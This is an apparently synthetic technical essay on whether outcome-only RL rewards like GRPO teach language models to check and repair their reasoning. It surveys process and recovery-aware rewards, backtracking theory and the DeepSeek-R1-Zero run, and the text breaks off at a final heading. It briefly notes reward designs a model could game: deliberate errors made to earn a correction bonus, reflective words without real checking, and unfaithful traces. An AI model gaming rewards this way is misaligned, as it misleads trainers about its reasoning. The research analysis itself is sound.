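# Do Outcome-Only Rewards Teach Language Models to Recover from Their Errors?

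## What do outcome rewards, process rewards and recovery-aware rewards each pay for?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the text of the high-scoring attempts more probable. In mathematics and programming, a program can score an attempt by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the code against tests. In the written working, or trace, the model often checks its own step or answer (self-verification). It may also abandon a line of reasoning and return to an earlier point to try another (backtracking).

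Researchers disagree about whether training has to reward these habits directly. Some hold that rewarding the final answer is enough to produce them. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, reported that reflection and verification emerged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model rewarded for little more than correct final answers. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) argues that training on problem-solving also teaches a model to judge single steps. Others hold that explicit rewards, for good steps or for catching and repairing bad ones, improve accuracy, save tokens or make the working more trustworthy. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a model trained with standard reinforcement learning on a two-attempt task seldom changed its first answer. *GRPO-VPS* (2026), using models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, reports higher accuracy than outcome-only training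 and outputs about a third shorter. But when Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four step-level rewards on a model of 1.5 billion parameters in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, none beat outcome-only training given the same training time. These studies rewarded rather different things, so their results are hard to compare.

### From a prompt to an update

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the preceding text. Training begins with a prompt, such as "What is 17 × 24?" The model generates several complete attempts, or rollouts, which differ because the sampling is random. Each rollout receives a numerical reward, and an update then changes the model's parameters to make tokens from the higher-reward rollouts more probable. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero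 for 10,400 steps, using 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. For *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r_G*, the advantage of rollout *i*, meaning how much better it did than the baseline expected for it, is

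$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token of rollout *i* receives this same advantage. Leaving aside some averaging, and the limits that keep the model close to its earlier versions, the update follows the direction

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})$$

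where *π_θ* is the probability that a model with parameters *θ* gives to token *t* of rollout *i*, after the question *q* and the tokens so far. *DRACO* (2026) spells out the effect: a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it alone. If every rollout in a group is right, or every one is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the prompt produces no update.

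*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that GRPO with an outcome reward separates good rollouts from bad ones but gives the decisive step in a rollout the same credit as the filler around it.

### One trace under several rewards

Suppose the model answers the multiplication question like this:

- Error: 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so the total is 340 + 58 = 398.
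- Check: 17 × 4 is 68, so 398 is wrong.
- Repair: 340 + 68 = 408. The answer is 408.

An **outcome reward** depends only on whether the final answer or end state is correct. The repaired trace gets a reward of 1. Suppose it belongs to a group of four rollouts: this one, one that reaches 408 without a slip, and two that make the slip and stop at 398. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. In the repaired trace, the mistaken "58" and the "68" that replaces it both get +1. The clean rollout also gets +1, so the signal doesn't favour avoiding the slip over fixing it.

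The update doesn't necessarily strengthen the error overall. The "58" appears in three of the four rollouts, once with +1 and twice with −1, while the check appears only in a successful rollout. Training with an outcome reward can separate the error from the check only through such differences across many rollouts.

A **process reward**, whatever its source, goes to intermediate steps of the reasoning. The obvious version rewards correct steps and penalizes incorrect ones, including the slip in the example. Its treatment of the check and the repair depends on the labelling convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people marked each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, but only up to the first incorrect step, so the check and the repair would get no label. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based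 feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators for the first major mistake and labelled everything from there on "incorrect", so even a good check and repair would count against the model.

Both groups used the labels to train a process reward model (PRM), a network that scores steps, and both conventions made sense for models that rarely recovered from errors. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) states the premise that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is, and acknowledges that this fails once a later step can correct an earlier one. The problem affects PRMs already in use. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) gave three PRMs solutions that all reached the right answer, some without errors and some with errors that the model had repaired. The best PRM accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the repaired ones, while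 the weakest accepted 79% and 27%.

Yang and colleagues therefore wrote two new labelling rules. A step that builds on an earlier error is labelled incorrect (error propagation), and a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach is labelled correct (error cessation). Under these rules, the steps in the example are labelled incorrect, correct, correct. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) uses a similar reward. Within a solution that ends correctly, each correct thought adds a fixed amount to the reward and each incorrect thought subtracts that amount. The amount is zero when every rollout in the group fails and largest when every one succeeds, so that the model loses little reward for early trial and error on a hard problem.

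A **recovery-aware reward** is a process reward that rewards detecting or repairing an earlier error, rather than only penalising the error. Error-cessation labels fit this definition when training uses them as rewards, though a repair then earns no more than any other correct step. Some designs target recovery more directly. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each attempt +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and each check +1 if it judges the attempt correctly and −1 if it doesn't, so the example earns −1, +1, +1.

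SCoRe, the method in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gives the model two separate attempts. Each attempt receives a reward *r* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the second also receives a bonus of *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁). *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reimplemented SCoRe with *α* = 10. If the first attempt answers 398 and the second gives the correct answer, 408, the first receives 0 and the second receives 1 + 10 = 11. A second attempt receives 1 if it keeps a correct answer and −10 if it changes a correct answer to a wrong one. If the two rewards were added and credited to the whole rollout, a wrong answer followed by a right one would receive 11 and two right answers would receive 2, which would favour making an error on purpose in order to fix it.

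In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a short reflection after a failed attempt and tries again. If the retry succeeds, the training code rewards only the reflection's tokens, setting the advantage of every other token to zero. In the example, this would reward the check but neither answer.

Some rewards encourage the vocabulary of reflection rather than recovery itself. *REA-RL* (2025) penalises responses with unusually few words such as "wait" and "check". A model that wrote "wait, let me check: 17 × 4 is 58, good" would satisfy that rule as well as one that noticed the error, so the reward isn't recovery-aware under the definition above.

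Even when a process reward penalises an error, the way step rewards are combined can give that error positive credit. In the process-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. Suppose an error, a check and a repair receive rewards of −1, +1 and +1. Ignoring normalisation, the error's tokens get an advantage of −1 + 1 + 1 = +1, the check's get +2, and the repair's get +1. The error's advantage is positive because it includes the rewards for the check and the repair. *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) warns of the same problem in agents that retry a task, where a naive calculation credits the retry's success to the mistakes that made the retry necessary.

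### Who supplies the signal, and where it lands

Discussions of process rewards often merge the question of who or what supplies the judgement (people, a learned scorer, or an answer key) with the question of where in the trace the resulting score is applied.

| Rule | Source of the signal | Error | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, GRPO advantage in the group of four | Answer key | +1 | +1 | +1 |
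| Labels of Lightman and colleagues | People | Negative | None | None |
| Labels of Uesato and colleagues | People | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Labels of Yang and colleagues | Language-model judge | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| Rewards of Ma and colleagues | Answer key | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| SCoRe with *α* = 10 | Answer key | 0 | Part of the second attempt | 11 for the second attempt |
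| Reward of Bensal and colleagues | Automatic pass/fail test | 0 | Positive | 0 |

Several of the rules that reward individual steps in the trace need no labels beyond the answer key that an outcome reward already uses. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) samples several continuations from each step and labels the step good if any of them reaches the correct answer. A softer version records the fraction that do. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a scorer on final-answer labels alone. It defines the reward as a ratio between the probabilities that two models give to the text, and uses the same ratio to score each step. Adding step labels from the *Math-Shepherd* data did not improve the scorer further.

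However, a label from continuations measures a step's chance of leading to the right answer, which differs from whether the step is correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of label and points out that a logically correct step need not have the better chance. Recovery widens the difference, because a wrong step can still lead to the right answer. If one continuation in eight corrects the "58", the strict *Math-Shepherd* rule labels the error good, and the softer rule gives it 1/8. In a hand-checked sample of 160 steps, the strict *Math-Shepherd* labels were 86% accurate with four continuations per step, and accuracy fell as the number of continuations grew, perhaps because more of them succeeded by luck. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrects the labels by asking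 a language model whether a step was correct, even where the later reasoning recovered.

Some familiar objections apply only to certain ways of producing scores. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models, for both whole answers and individual steps, because large-scale training tends to exploit their flaws and retraining them takes substantial resources. That objection doesn't apply to a rule that compares each attempt with an answer key. Similarly, Singh and colleagues found that sampled continuations consumed 91% of all generated tokens, but this figure applies to only one way of obtaining step scores. SCoRe samples no such continuations, although its second attempt also uses tokens.

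### Detection, location and repair

Error recovery means detecting an error in one's own reasoning, locating it, and continuing to a correct result. In the example, detection is finding that 398 is wrong, location is tracing the error to 17 × 4, and repair is computing the new sum. A model can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, found separate difficulties in noticing an inherited error and in undoing its effects. In *REPOT* (2026), where a model writes a plan as a program and a verifier runs it, models recovered from 20.7% of deliberately inserted errors when they received only the error feedback, and from 80.7% when they also received a trusted checkpoint from just before the failure. The checkpoint provides a verified state as well as the error's location, so the gap can't be due only to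 difficulty locating the error.

The rewards apply to different parts of this sequence. Ma and colleagues reward detection by rewarding accurate checks, including those that rightly confirm a correct answer, where there is nothing to recover from. SCoRe's bonus rewards repair, regardless of how the model got there. The reflection reward in *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* comes closest to rewarding the model for locating the error. A reflection receives the return of the retry that follows it, with a discount for wasted steps, so a diagnosis that points to the wrong place tends to receive less.

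### Soundness and faithfulness

A claim that a reward improves the reasoning itself can mean that it improves soundness or that it improves faithfulness. A written trace is sound if its steps are correct and support the answer, and faithful if it accurately describes what produced the answer.

People can judge whether a trace is sound by reading it. Uesato and colleagues measured soundness with a trace error rate, the share of problems with correct final answers in which the trace contains at least one incorrect step. This measure is poorly suited to recovery because the repaired multiplication counts as an error, just as a trace in which two mistakes cancel out would. A model that learned to write down its mistakes and fix them could score worse than one that made the same mistakes but didn't write them down.

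The text alone doesn't show whether a trace is faithful. If the network's internal computation had already determined the answer, 408, before the first token of the check, the check would be correct arithmetic but a false account of where the answer came from. Conversely, a trace can accurately report a bad step that did lead to the answer. Every reward in the table scores the answer or the written steps, so a check that didn't affect the answer gets the same reward as one that did.

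## Can a reward for the final answer teach backtracking in principle?

When a model makes a mistake, repairs it and reaches the right answer, an outcome reward credits the mistake as much as the repair. Whether this teaches the model to make mistakes depends on the other rollouts, as a small example can show.

Suppose a model generates 100 rollouts for one problem. At a certain step, it makes an error in half of them and a sound move in the other half. It reaches the right answer in 30 of the 50 rollouts without the error (60%) and in 10 of the 50 with it (20%). The overall success rate, 40%, is the baseline. Every token of a correct rollout then gets a credit of 1 − 0.4 = +0.6, and every token of a wrong one gets 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. This calculation omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which rescales every credit by the same factor.

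Each of the 10 recovered rollouts contributes +0.6 to the error's total, and each of the 40 failed ones contributes −0.4. The total is 6 − 16 = −10, a mean of −0.2 over the 50 rollouts, while the sound move gets a mean of +0.2. Training therefore makes the error less likely, even though the recovered rollouts reinforce it.

The mean of −0.2 is also the amount by which the error changed the model's chance of success, from 40% to 20%. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, prove that the two always match. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that the model, continuing from the text *s*, ends with a correct answer. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the advantage of the token written at step *t* is

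$$A(s_t, a_t) = \Delta p_t = p(s_{t+1}) - p(s_t)$$

Over a whole rollout, these increments add up to the final reward minus the starting probability. In the example, they split the credit as follows.

| Rollouts | Number | GRPO credit on every token | Change in success probability at the step | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound move, correct answer | 30 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Sound move, wrong answer | 20 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
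| Error, correct answer | 10 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Error, wrong answer | 40 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

GRPO applies the sum of the last two columns to every token, so the error in a recovered rollout also receives the repair's +0.8. But the last column averages zero both over the 50 rollouts with the error and over the 50 without it, so pooling the rollouts leaves only the change at the step itself. Pang and Wang show that for large groups the expected GRPO update equals the one built from the increments, multiplied by 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate on the problem. Here that factor is about 2. So GRPO gives decisive steps and filler the same credit within one rollout, but their average credit over many rollouts differs.

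### Do outcome rewards reinforce errors?

Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026) state the opposite view as a theorem in *AGENTICRAG-R1*. They train agents that search for information and can delete faulty entries from a memory, and they argue that an outcome reward without such deletion amplifies errors. In their proof, every step in a rollout receives an equal share of the final reward. A positive reward therefore makes any erroneous step in the rollout more likely, and this bias accumulates over many updates.

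That is right about the update from a single recovered rollout, but it doesn't describe the average over a group. The proof leaves out GRPO's comparison between rollouts, an assumption stated in a footnote, so a failed rollout, with a reward of zero, contributes nothing to the update.

Even without that pressure, the conclusion doesn't follow. The probabilities of the possible moves at a step sum to one, so raising the probability of the sound move lowers the probability of the error. In the example, the error occurs in half of all rollouts but only a quarter of the successful ones, so a model trained only on its successful rollouts would still make the error less often.

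Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) share the worry in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, where they call it trial-and-error solidification, but their measurements count against its strong form. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to analyse satellite data with software tools. After supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% of its turns triggered an error. GRPO with a plain right-or-wrong reward cut this to 10.3% and raised accuracy from 41.5% to 58.5%. When they also set the advantage of error turns in successful rollouts to zero, the error rate fell to 8.0% and accuracy reached 61.9%. The misplaced credit may therefore have done some harm, but outcome-only training still cut the error rate by two thirds.

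But fewer errors don't necessarily mean better recovery. The average number of turns per task fell from 17.4 to 11.7 under the plain reward, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest the model may have avoided errors by exploring less.

An outcome-only reward can also penalize attempts to recover when the rollout fails. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes a shopping agent that clicks on the wrong product, searches again twice, and still fails. GRPO gives the two new searches the same negative credit as the wrong click. *TRIAGE* says this teaches the agent not to search again after a mistake.

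The comparison with other rollouts matters here too, because repair attempts become more likely if they succeed more often than pressing on from the same position. Suppose that in the example the model attempts a repair in 25 of the 50 rollouts with the error, and 10 of those attempts succeed. In the other 25 it presses on and always fails. The repair attempts get an average credit of (10 × 0.6 − 15 × 0.4)/25 = 0, while pressing on gets −0.4. Training therefore shifts the model from pressing on towards attempting repairs, even though most of the repairs failed. If neither option ever works, the reward favours neither.

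Ouyang and colleagues also worry about successful rollouts that score below their group's average, because the repair then gets negative credit too. This can't happen when the reward is 1 or 0, because a correct rollout gets the highest possible score. It can happen when the reward also penalizes extra turns or errors, as their full reward does.

The credit assigned to each step is noisy. In the example, the credit on the error has a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A group of 16 rollouts would contain about eight errors, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.14, so a single update can reinforce the error. *AdaStep* (2026) gives examples from GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. Two shopping rollouts made the same correct choice of pack size and both succeeded, one in 8 steps and one in 23. The choice received an advantage of 3.33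 in the short rollout and −1.51 in the long one. In another task, the agent had to put a cooled pot on a stove, and four rollouts included cleaning the pot, which did nothing to cool it. Cleaning received 4.13 in the one rollout that succeeded and −0.74 in each of the others, an average of about +0.5.

*InT* (2026) points out that in longer traces, one step's contribution is harder to separate from that of the steps after it, and found that more than 60% of the first errors in failed rollouts came after the 50th step. This suggests that outcome-only training needs many rollouts, and that rewarding the right step could take fewer. It doesn't show that outcome-only training teaches the wrong lesson on average.

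### Learning to retreat from a dead end

The direction of an update is one thing. Whether a long series of updates ends in a model that backtracks is another, and Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove that it can. Their title compares reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check, with supervised fine-tuning. They represent reasoning as a search through a graph:

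- A source leads to a fork, where *W* branches begin.
- Each branch is a row of *K* "diamonds". A diamond is a pair of nodes with *L* parallel edges between them, and a single edge connects it to the next diamond.
- Each branch ends in a leaf, and one of the *W* leaves, chosen at random, is the target.

The model is far simpler than a language model. It chooses its next move based only on the last edge it travelled and the direction of travel. Its choices don't depend on the target, so it can only walk down a branch, find out whether the leaf is the right one, and, if it isn't, return to the fork and pick again. Before post-training, it chooses uniformly among the available edges, including the one it has just used. With *L* = 5, a model that has entered a diamond from either side crosses it with probability 5/6, but then leaves on the far side with probability only 1/6, because five of the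 six available edges lead back.

Wei and Kim first fine-tune this model to imitate shortest paths from the source to a leaf. The probabilities of both forward moves, crossing a diamond and leaving it, approach 1. Shortest paths contain no backward moves, so the training loss has no gradient for positions in which the model faces back towards the fork, and the probabilities there stay at 5/6 and 1/6. The model walks straight to a leaf, usually the wrong one, and must then find its way back by chance. The probability of making the two good choices needed to retreat through one diamond is 5/6 × 1/6 = 5/36, and any bad choice sends the model back to the leaf.

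They then train a copy of the original model by reinforcement learning. It generates its own walks, which stop when they reach the target, and receives the reward

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\{y \text{ reaches } x\} - \beta\,|y|$$

where *x* is the target, *y* the walk, |*y*| its length and *β* the price of a step. Wei and Kim prove that this training brings all four probabilities, backward as well as forward, arbitrarily close to 1 in finite time.

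The model's forward moves improve from the beginning, but it learns to retreat in some positions before others. A model facing backwards near a leaf has probably just visited that leaf and found it wrong, so early updates make retreat more likely there. They do the same near the fork, where other branches are available. In the middle of a branch, though, a model facing backwards may have come from a wrong leaf, or it may have turned round by accident on its way to a leaf it has never checked. Early updates there can make retreat less likely. As forward moves become reliable, accidental turns disappear, so the model faces backwards only after finding a wrong leaf. From then on, updates make retreat more likely everywhere.

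The outcome-trained model's search takes on the order of *WK* steps, while the imitator's takes on the order of *W* × *L*ᴷ. In Wei and Kim's run with *W* = *K* = 15 and *L* = 5, the expected search time under reinforcement learning settled at 4*WK* = 900 steps. Ignoring constants, the imitator would need about 460 billion steps (15 × 5¹⁵). This is an underestimate, because the recursion in their proof grows by a factor of (*L* + 1)²/*L* per diamond, which is 7.2 here (the inverse of 5/36) rather than the 5 used above.

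### What the theorem depends on

The reward in the proof combines an outcome reward with a length penalty, and all the learning comes from the penalty. A walk stops only when it reaches the target, and a random walk on a finite graph of this kind always reaches it eventually. The outcome term is therefore 1 for every walk and can't favour one over another, and the advantages in the proof are measured in steps saved. Wei and Kim expect a cap on walk length to have the same effect as the penalty. That is plausible, since a slow search would then often fail, but they don't prove it.

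A reward for correctness alone doesn't limit how long the search takes. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a related task: the input describes two separate chains of nodes and a starting node, and the model must name the last node of the chain that contains it. The reward depends only on that answer. They construct a model that usually steps backwards, occasionally steps forwards, and almost never changes chain. Its search can be made arbitrarily long and still earn a nearly perfect reward, although none of its frequent backtracking is useful. They also prove that training on this reward, given suitable problems, still leads the model to take the direct route. Training can therefore produce an efficient search even though the reward itself doesn't favour one.

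The exponential gap also depends on the model having no memory, whereas a language model can consult everything it has written, including the approaches it has already tried. Wei and Kim consider an external search program that prevents the model from using the same edge twice in the same direction. With that help, the imitator needs a time of order *WKL*, so in the run above its disadvantage would shrink from a factor of billions to about five. Real models probably fall between the two cases, since they may not make good use of the record in their context.

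Finally, the comparison is between outcome-only rewards and imitation of perfect solutions. Wei and Kim prove that a model fine-tuned on the outcome-trained model's walks, including their dead ends and retreats, searches just as efficiently as that model. Supervised training can therefore teach backtracking if its examples include backtracking.

Ouyang and colleagues found something similar in practice. When they fine-tuned models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on 1,200 error-free demonstrations, the share of turns that triggered errors rose from 45.8% to 57.4% in the smaller model and from 53.1% to 57.8% in the larger. Fine-tuning on the same number of demonstrations that included mistakes and repairs lowered the shares to 36.9% and 23.7%, respectively. Both results concern experience of failure, which a model gets automatically in reinforcement learning but not from error-free demonstrations.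 Neither compares outcome rewards with process rewards, so Wei and Kim's theorem can't show that rewarding checks or repairs would be unnecessary.

### Practice depends on visits

For each position *s* and move *a*, the gradient in Wei and Kim's proof is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \Theta_{s,a}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,d_x(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A_x(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here *J* is the expected reward, and Θ_{s,a} is the parameter that controls how strongly the model prefers move *a* in position *s*. The factor *d_x*(*s*) is the expected number of visits to *s* before the model reaches target *x*, *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability of move *a* in that position, and *A_x*(*s*, *a*) is the move's advantage. If the model never enters a position, it learns nothing there. This is why perfect demonstrations don't teach the model to retreat, and it limits how much recovery a model can learn from its own rollouts.

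In the 100-rollout example, the model enters the post-error position 50 times, attempts a repair half the time, and has a success rate 40 percentage points higher when it does. With two options, the last two factors multiply to *π*(1 − *π*) times the difference in success, where *π* is the probability of attempting a repair. The pressure towards repair is therefore 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.05. If training reduces the error to 5 rollouts in 100 and the other factors stay the same, the pressure drops to 0.005. Outcome-only training teaches the model to avoid errors and to repair them at the same time, but as the model makes fewer errors, it gets less practice at repairing them. It could become accurate on its training problems and still be poor at recovering from errors on other problems.

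Two features of Wei and Kim's setup hide this problem. First, on their graph, a model that can't tell where the target is will enter a wrong branch 14 times out of 15 however well it has trained, so it keeps reaching dead ends. Second, they use only the sign of each gradient, so the model learns what to do at a rarely visited position as fast as at a common one. With ordinary gradients, it would learn more slowly at the rare positions.

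The pressure also depends on how likely the model is to attempt a repair. If it did so in 2% of cases instead of half, *π*(1 − *π*) would fall from 0.25 to about 0.02, weakening the pressure by a factor of about 13. Training from failure states, in which some rollouts start just after an error, puts the model in those states more often but doesn't by itself make it attempt a repair.

An experiment by Pang and Wang shows that learned behaviour can depend closely on the training conditions. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model the code of a function and an output string, and trained it with an outcome reward to find inputs that produce the output. On problems like those in training, it worked backwards through the function in 85% of cases and reached about 90% accuracy. On three harder sets, it worked backwards less than half the time. Otherwise it guessed whole strings, often looping until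 it hit the token limit, without returning to the better strategy it had available. When the functions also changed the length of the string, accuracy fell to 6%. Mixing in problems with a single solution, where working backwards has a clearer advantage, restored much of the strategy and the accuracy.

### When the final answer teaches the wrong thing, or nothing

An outcome reward favours a step if the step raises the chance of success for the model *as it currently is*. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out what follows. Their model solves a problem in *S* steps, choosing one of several fixed operations at each, and trains only on its successful rollouts. For operation *j* at step *s* they define the task-advantage ratio

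$$\rho_{s,j} = \frac{P(\text{success}\mid j \text{ chosen at } s)}{P(\text{success}\mid j \text{ not chosen at } s)}$$

The expected update makes the operation more likely when the ratio is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. The error in the 100-rollout example has a ratio of 0.2/0.6, or one third. If the correct operation at every step keeps a ratio of at least 1 + *α*, and every wrong operation's ratio stays below 1, training finds the correct sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of *S*.

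Sometimes *α* is tiny, as in Barzilai and colleagues' example of parity. The input is a string of +1s and −1s, and the answer is the product of a hidden subset of them. The model goes through the string and decides whether to include each entry. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so a correct decision about one entry helps only if all the other decisions are correct too. For a string of length *d* and a model that starts by choosing at random, *α* is 1/2^(*d*−1), about two in a million for 20 entries, and training time grows exponentially with *d*. Barzilai and colleagues doubt that ordinary reasoning problems are often like this, because partly correct work usually improves the odds of a correct answer.

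For that more favourable case, they suppose that a wrong step still leads to a correct answer with some probability *λ*, which they describe as the chance of recovering from it. *α* is then at least (1 − *λ*)/*λ*, however long the solution, and their bound on training time grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *λ*). That factor is 1.25 when the model recovers from a fifth of its errors, 10 when it recovers from nine tenths, and 100 when it recovers from 99%. Good recovery thus weakens the pressure to avoid errors. This pressure vanishes as *λ* approaches 1, and only a penalty for length, or a reward on the steps themselves, would then favour a solution without errors over one that corrects them. Barzilai and colleagues treat *λ* as fixed, so their analysis covers how recovery affects learning, but not how a model learns to recover.

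Their other negative result is that training can settle on a wrong procedure when the starting model is weak. The input is the digit 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The checker accepts 1-1-1, 2-1-1 and 1-2-2, so always writing 1 succeeds every time, while always writing 2 succeeds only when the input is 1. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability *p* at each step. If it writes 1 first, it succeeds with probability *p*, because the next digit must also be 1. If it writes 2 first, it succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)/2, because the next digit must be 2 and the input must have been 1. Writing 1 first is therefore the better choice only when *p* exceeds one third. Below that, training pushes the model towards always writing 2, and it stays at 50% success.

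Noticing an error can put a model in the same position. Under an outcome reward, noticing helps only if the model can then fix the error. If the model usually makes a worse mistake instead, the expected update discourages noticing, even though noticing is the correct first step. A progress reward, which scores each stretch of reasoning by how much it changes the probability of success, would have the same weakness if that probability were measured with the same weak model.

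Ran-Milo and colleagues show that learning also depends on the training problems. In their chain task, a problem is easy if the starting node lies near the end of its chain. They prove that when easy problems make up a sufficient share of the training data, a simple one-layer transformer learns in polynomial time to follow the chain node by node, and then solves problems longer than any it trained on. When the share of easy problems vanishes, even exponentially long training leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged. The likely reason is that an untrained model starting far from the end moves back and forth between the two chains and finishes on either about equally often, so its final answer carries almost no information about any single step. Near the end, one or two lucky steps are enough to earn the reward, and longer problems require the same steps.

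The procedure their model learns goes straight to the answer without having to recover from errors, so applying the result to recovery is an extrapolation. This would suggest that training problems need to include errors the model can sometimes repair within a step or two. If the model never repairs an error, an outcome reward has no repair to reinforce, and when every rollout in a group fails, GRPO makes no update.

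## Did outcome-only training create error recovery, or strengthen what the model already did?

To tell how much of a trained model's error recovery the reward created, we need to know what the model already did before training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known test case.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the run in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which *Nature* published eight months after the *DeepSeek-R1* preprint. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. This base model had learned to predict text from web pages and books, but had not been fine-tuned on instructions or worked solutions. They used a fixed prompt to instruct the model to reason first and then answer, with each part in its own tags.

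The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags, so it wasn't strictly an outcome-only reward. But the second part didn't depend on what the model wrote between the tags, which means neither part directly rewarded checking or backtracking.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for US high-school students, the average score of a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy rose most on the hardest problems, from about 55% to 90% on level 5, while accuracy on levels 1 to 3 reached 90–95% early and stayed there. The traces also grew longer throughout training.

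To measure reflection, DeepSeek-AI asked three people for words that signal it and merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". According to the paper's supplement, the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly appeared in the early steps, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

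Longer responses explain at least part of the first figure, because longer text contains more of every common word, including "but" and "however". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 MATH problems to both DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The average correct response grew from 621 characters to 4,965, and the average incorrect one from 1,039 to 8,206, so both became about eight times as long. The first figure and these lengths come from different samples, but together they leave open the possibility that reflective words became no more frequent per page.

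Length alone can't explain the rise of "wait", which went from almost nothing to heavy use, but the timing of the rise makes its cause harder to identify. At step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length of a rollout from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and Guo and colleagues attribute a jump in accuracy and length to that change. A rollout that hits the limit before giving an answer earns no accuracy reward, so a higher limit makes long bouts of rechecking more likely to be rewarded. The spikes in "wait" might reflect a new stage in the model's learning, as the supplement suggests, or they might be partly due to the higher limit.

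The passage that made the run famous comes from an intermediate version of the model. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x, \qquad a>1$$

Guo and colleagues present an excerpt as an example of a model learning to rethink. The model squares both sides of an equation twice and reaches a fourth-degree equation in *x*. Then it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the original equation, where it starts with the same squaring as before. The printed excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer. Their description is fair, but the model's algebra was correct before it restarted, so the excerpt contains no error for it to recover from.

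A single run of this kind shows that, with this base model and enough computation, reflective text and accuracy can increase together even with no examples of reflection in post-training. Without a comparison run, it can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the base model and the length limit. It also can't show that the reflection improved accuracy, since training could have increased both independently.

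DeepSeek-R1, the model most people have used, is much weaker evidence because DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned it on example traces before its reinforcement learning began. Annotators and a language model took DeepSeek-R1-Zero traces with correct answers and rewrote them as first-person thinking, and the team preferred traces that included reflection and verification. A later stage added about 600,000 more reasoning examples. According to the supplement, the vivid style of R1's reasoning mainly reflects choices by DeepSeek's engineers. The initial fine-tuning didn't help with hard mathematics at first. An early version of R1 scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%, and the finished model scored 79.8%.

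### Reflection before reinforcement learning

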